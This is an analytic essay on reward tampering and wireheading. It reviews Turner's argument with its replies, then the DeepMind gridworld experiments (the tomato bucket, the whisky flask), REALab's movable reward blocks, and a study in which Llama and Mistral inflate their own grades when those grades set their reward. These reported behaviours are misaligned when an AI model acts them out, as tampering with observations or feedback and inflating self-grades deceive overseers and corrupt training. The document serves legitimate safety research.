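A sceptic can accept the results of all these runs and still doubt that they show anything about other AI systems. The designer wrote a program that chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward, gave it a model containing a plan with an enormous reward, and watched it choose that plan. Majha and colleagues come close to conceding the point when they repeat Aslanides's remark that wireheading is "almost by definition" the sensible choice for a reward maximiser. The runs don't show whether training a system with rewards produces a reward maximiser.

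Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training an agent with reward does not generally make it a reward optimiser. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. In his account, a reward during training changes the agent's network so that certain actions become more likely in similar situations, but it does not automatically make the agent care about reward.

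Turner's example is an AI that learns to put rubbish in a bin while a person presses a reward button after each success. Training strengthens the parts of the network that recognise rubbish and guide the AI to put it in the bin. The AI may later work out what the button does, but its training has never reinforced decisions based on that knowledge, so Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button. It might avoid the button, because pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and lead the AI to put less rubbish in the bin.

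Some theorems guarantee that a learning method will eventually maximise reward, but they require the agent to explore thoroughly. Turner compares this to a person whose learning algorithm forces them to cross the world to take cocaine because the drug would be extremely rewarding. Real learners leave most options untried, whereas agents in small gridworlds come much closer to meeting the theorems' conditions. The Q-learning agents that settled on a corrupt tile in Everitt and colleagues' experiment had a million steps to explore only 25 positions, so their behaviour is not strong evidence against Turner's argument.

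Turner accepts the usual prediction about AIXI, saying it "will always kill you and then wirehead forever" unless its reward is something like a constant. He argues that this doesn't matter in practice because AIXI maximises reward explicitly, and he knows of no real training method whose products become more like AIXI as they improve. In 2023 he added a note that the post addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, which use rewards to adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without learning a model of its environment.

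### Replies to Turner

One commenter replies that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to get more reward by choosing actions for the reward it expects from them than by simply trying to do the task. Training should therefore favour the reward-seeking agent over time. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano adds that incomplete exploration would plausibly teach the agent to value the task instead of the reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he considers an extremely strong condition.

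The researcher Steve Byrnes replies that reward and task may coincide in the agent's early experience. The agent could come to value the task during that period and, if it is intelligent enough, might then avoid experiences that would change its values. Lukas Finnveden thinks this is less plausible if small differences between reward and task appear throughout training. For example, an agent that learns from human ratings can almost always get slightly higher ratings by working out what the rater will like.

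A contributor to the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that even model-free training can produce a system that optimises reward. In the contributor's example, a simple network trained with REINFORCE learns to pick the left of two levers, the only one that gives reward. If the experimenter then stops training and moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps picking the left one.

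A network with memory, trained in the same way but with its past rewards as input, can learn to switch levers after about five failures, and it can still do this after training, when its weights are fixed. REINFORCE has no model of the levers, but the network it trains keeps track of which lever gives reward.

This example shows that the training method alone does not determine whether a system pursues reward. It does not show that the network would tamper with its reward, because finding the rewarded lever was its intended task. Turner's argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that the AIXIjs result applies to trained networks, but it does not establish that they are safe from wireheading. Researchers have to test that directly, because it depends on how a particular network learns.

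### Agents that find the tampering option themselves

An experimenter can build less into a demonstration by letting the agent discover the tampering option through experience. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) introduced a set of small test worlds. The agent in each world receives an ordinary reward, while a performance score hidden from the agent measures what the designers want.

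In one world, the agent is meant to water tomatoes by walking over them. The tomatoes dry out at random, and the agent's reward is the number that look watered. If it steps onto a bucket tile, the bucket covers its head and every tomato looks watered. Leike and colleagues link this to the delusion box. Unlike Aslanides's blue tile, the bucket works only while the agent is on its tile, so the agent has to keep choosing to stay there.

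Leike and colleagues trained two neural-network agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps with each of 20 random seeds. Both learned to alter their observations instead of watering the tomatoes, although nobody had given them a model of the bucket. The researchers left out the worst-performing quarter of the runs because A2C's training was unstable, so the averages describe the more successful runs and do not give a rate for all of them.

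Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the test may seem unfair, because an agent that sees only the reward cannot distinguish between a bucket that hides dry tomatoes and a sprinkler that waters them all. They expected both agents to fail, since neither had any mechanism for dealing with the problem. The result was as predictable as the one with the blue tile, but here the agents learned the behaviour from experience.

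Another of these worlds changes the agent's own behaviour, which no tile in AIXIjs does. The agent can drink a flask of whisky for 5 points on its way to gold worth 50 points. After drinking, it acts at random 90% of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold.

The standard version of Rainbow, which uses Q-learning, drank the whisky. Q-learning values an action as if the agent will act optimally afterwards, even if the whisky will prevent that. A version that used Sarsa, which learns from what the agent actually does next, avoided the whisky. The two versions differed only in this learning rule, so a result for one agent may not hold even for a very similar one.

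Leike and colleagues suggest that small test worlds could serve as "minimal safety checks", because an algorithm that behaves unsafely in one is unlikely to behave safely in a complex real-world setting. This argument is reasonable for the same algorithm in a harder environment, but it does not justify conclusions about a different algorithm. Leike and colleagues also acknowledge that a set of tests can reveal problems in an agent but cannot show that it has none.

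### A world without a secure reward channel

In AIXIjs and the tomato world, a programmer chooses a special tile that corrupts what the agent receives. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) instead simulates a 3D world in which the agent can physically interfere with the feedback system. The reward is stored as the distance along one axis between two blocks in the room, with no separate reward channel, and the agent can push the blocks or carry them away.

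*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) reports experiments in which the agent corrupts only the next reading if it moves one block, but every later reading if it moves the other.

The agent's task was to collect small apples worth 1 point and a large apple worth 10 points behind a locked door. Kumar and colleagues describe how three kinds of agent behaved:

- An ordinary reward-seeking agent went straight to the blocks, carried them around and ignored the apples.
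- An imitation learner, which used the blocks to receive examples of what to do, collected apples and left the blocks alone.
- An agent that received advice about the value of each action collected apples until it came right next to a block, then picked the block up. It tried to maximise the advised value one step at a time, so a distant block did not tempt it.

An agent's behaviour therefore depended on the kind of feedback it received and how it used that feedback, as well as on whether it could tamper. Kumar and colleagues propose REALab as a "unit test" (a small check of one component) that developers could run before using an agent where it might be able to tamper.

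One weakness REALab shares with the blue tile is that the reward-seeking agent faced an easy choice, because moving the blocks changed the reward far more than the apples did. Kumar and colleagues also have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from failing to maintain the feedback system. They recommend measuring how much the stored values change and comparing the agent's tampering and task performance with a baseline agent's.

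They also discuss what makes tampering more likely in other systems. A capable agent can more easily find ways to tamper, and it has more opportunity if its task involves the same people or objects that provide its feedback. Tampering is more attractive when its effects are large and lasting. These conditions help identify systems worth testing, but they do not establish how likely a particular system is to tamper.

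### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting tested whether language models would learn to inflate their own grades if those grades determined their reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and used REINFORCE, one of the methods Turner's post addresses.

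The experiment had three conditions. Grade inflation is the average grade a model gave itself minus its average accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Condition | Model grades itself | Reward comes from | Grade inflation in summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score | Not applicable |
| Honest | Yes | External score | About 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | About 0.92 |

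When Llama's own grade set its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. The models also overrated their summaries in the Honest condition, where they gained nothing by it. Using the grade as the reward widened the gap between grade and accuracy by about 0.37, through higher grades, worse summaries or both.

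Africa and Ting also prove that an ideal reward maximiser would choose to manipulate its grade. Suppose manipulation always gives the maximum reward of 1, while honest work gives an average of at most r_task, which is less than 1. Even if the agent does honest work for only one step and then manipulates for ever, it loses at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\left(r_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)=1-r_{\text{task}}$$

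where γ is the discount factor. At an honest average of 0.2, the loss is at least 0.8. The proof describes the best possible policy and does not guarantee that training will find it, so the experiment adds something that the proof cannot.

Africa and Ting's experiment also tests whether training leads a model to inflate its own grades, which a demonstration with a known tile cannot test. Aslanides gave his planner an objective that added up future rewards and almost certainly gave it a model of the tile. Africa and Ting's models had no built-in search for reward, so any added inflation had to come from training. The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same self-grading prompt and differed only in whether the grade controlled the reward. The published AIXIjs runs include no such comparison.

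However, the result does not settle the dispute with Turner. REINFORCE makes high grades more likely when high rewards follow them, so his account would also predict grade inflation. The models may have learned a habit of writing high grades without learning to pursue reward. To find out, an experimenter could stop the training, start rewarding low grades, and show the model the rewards it received. A model that pursued reward should switch to low grades, while one that had only learned the habit should not.

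Every prompt included a request for a grade, so the experiment also does not test whether a system can infer from indirect evidence that it could control its reward.

The Selfgrade results bear on the prediction that an agent will lose interest in the task after taking control of its reward. In this condition, the reward no longer depended on the quality of the answer, and Llama mostly abandoned the tasks. Mistral inflated its grades but still reached an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic. Losing the incentive does not always make a model stop doing the task, at least within 500 rounds.

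Grade inflation was worst in summarisation and about 0.20 for film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest this is because the quality of a summary is more ambiguous. A simpler possibility is that summarisation left more room for inflation. A grade cannot exceed 1, so a model with an accuracy of 0.05 can inflate its grade by up to 0.95, while one with an accuracy of 0.75 can inflate it by only 0.25. Africa and Ting caution that they tested only two fairly small models, and they do not say how many times they trained each one. Their results show that this kind of training can produce grade inflation, but not how common it would be in larger systems.

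Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested newer models on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds without explaining the goals, rewards or dangers. In the tomato world, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 in observed reward but only 3.41 on the hidden score, over 100 episodes. This is consistent with the model spending some time on the bucket, but it is weak evidence of deliberate tampering, because the observed reward was far below the maximum of about 55 and the model might have stepped onto the bucket without knowing its effect. Apparently safe behaviour can also be misleading. In another world, Qwen3-235B-Thinking did not resist being switched off, but only because it mistook the switch-off tile for an item to collect. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models directly on the observed reward, which widened the gap between observed and hidden scores. They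 trained on four worlds that did not include the tomato world, so that result concerns loopholes in the reward, not tampering with observations.
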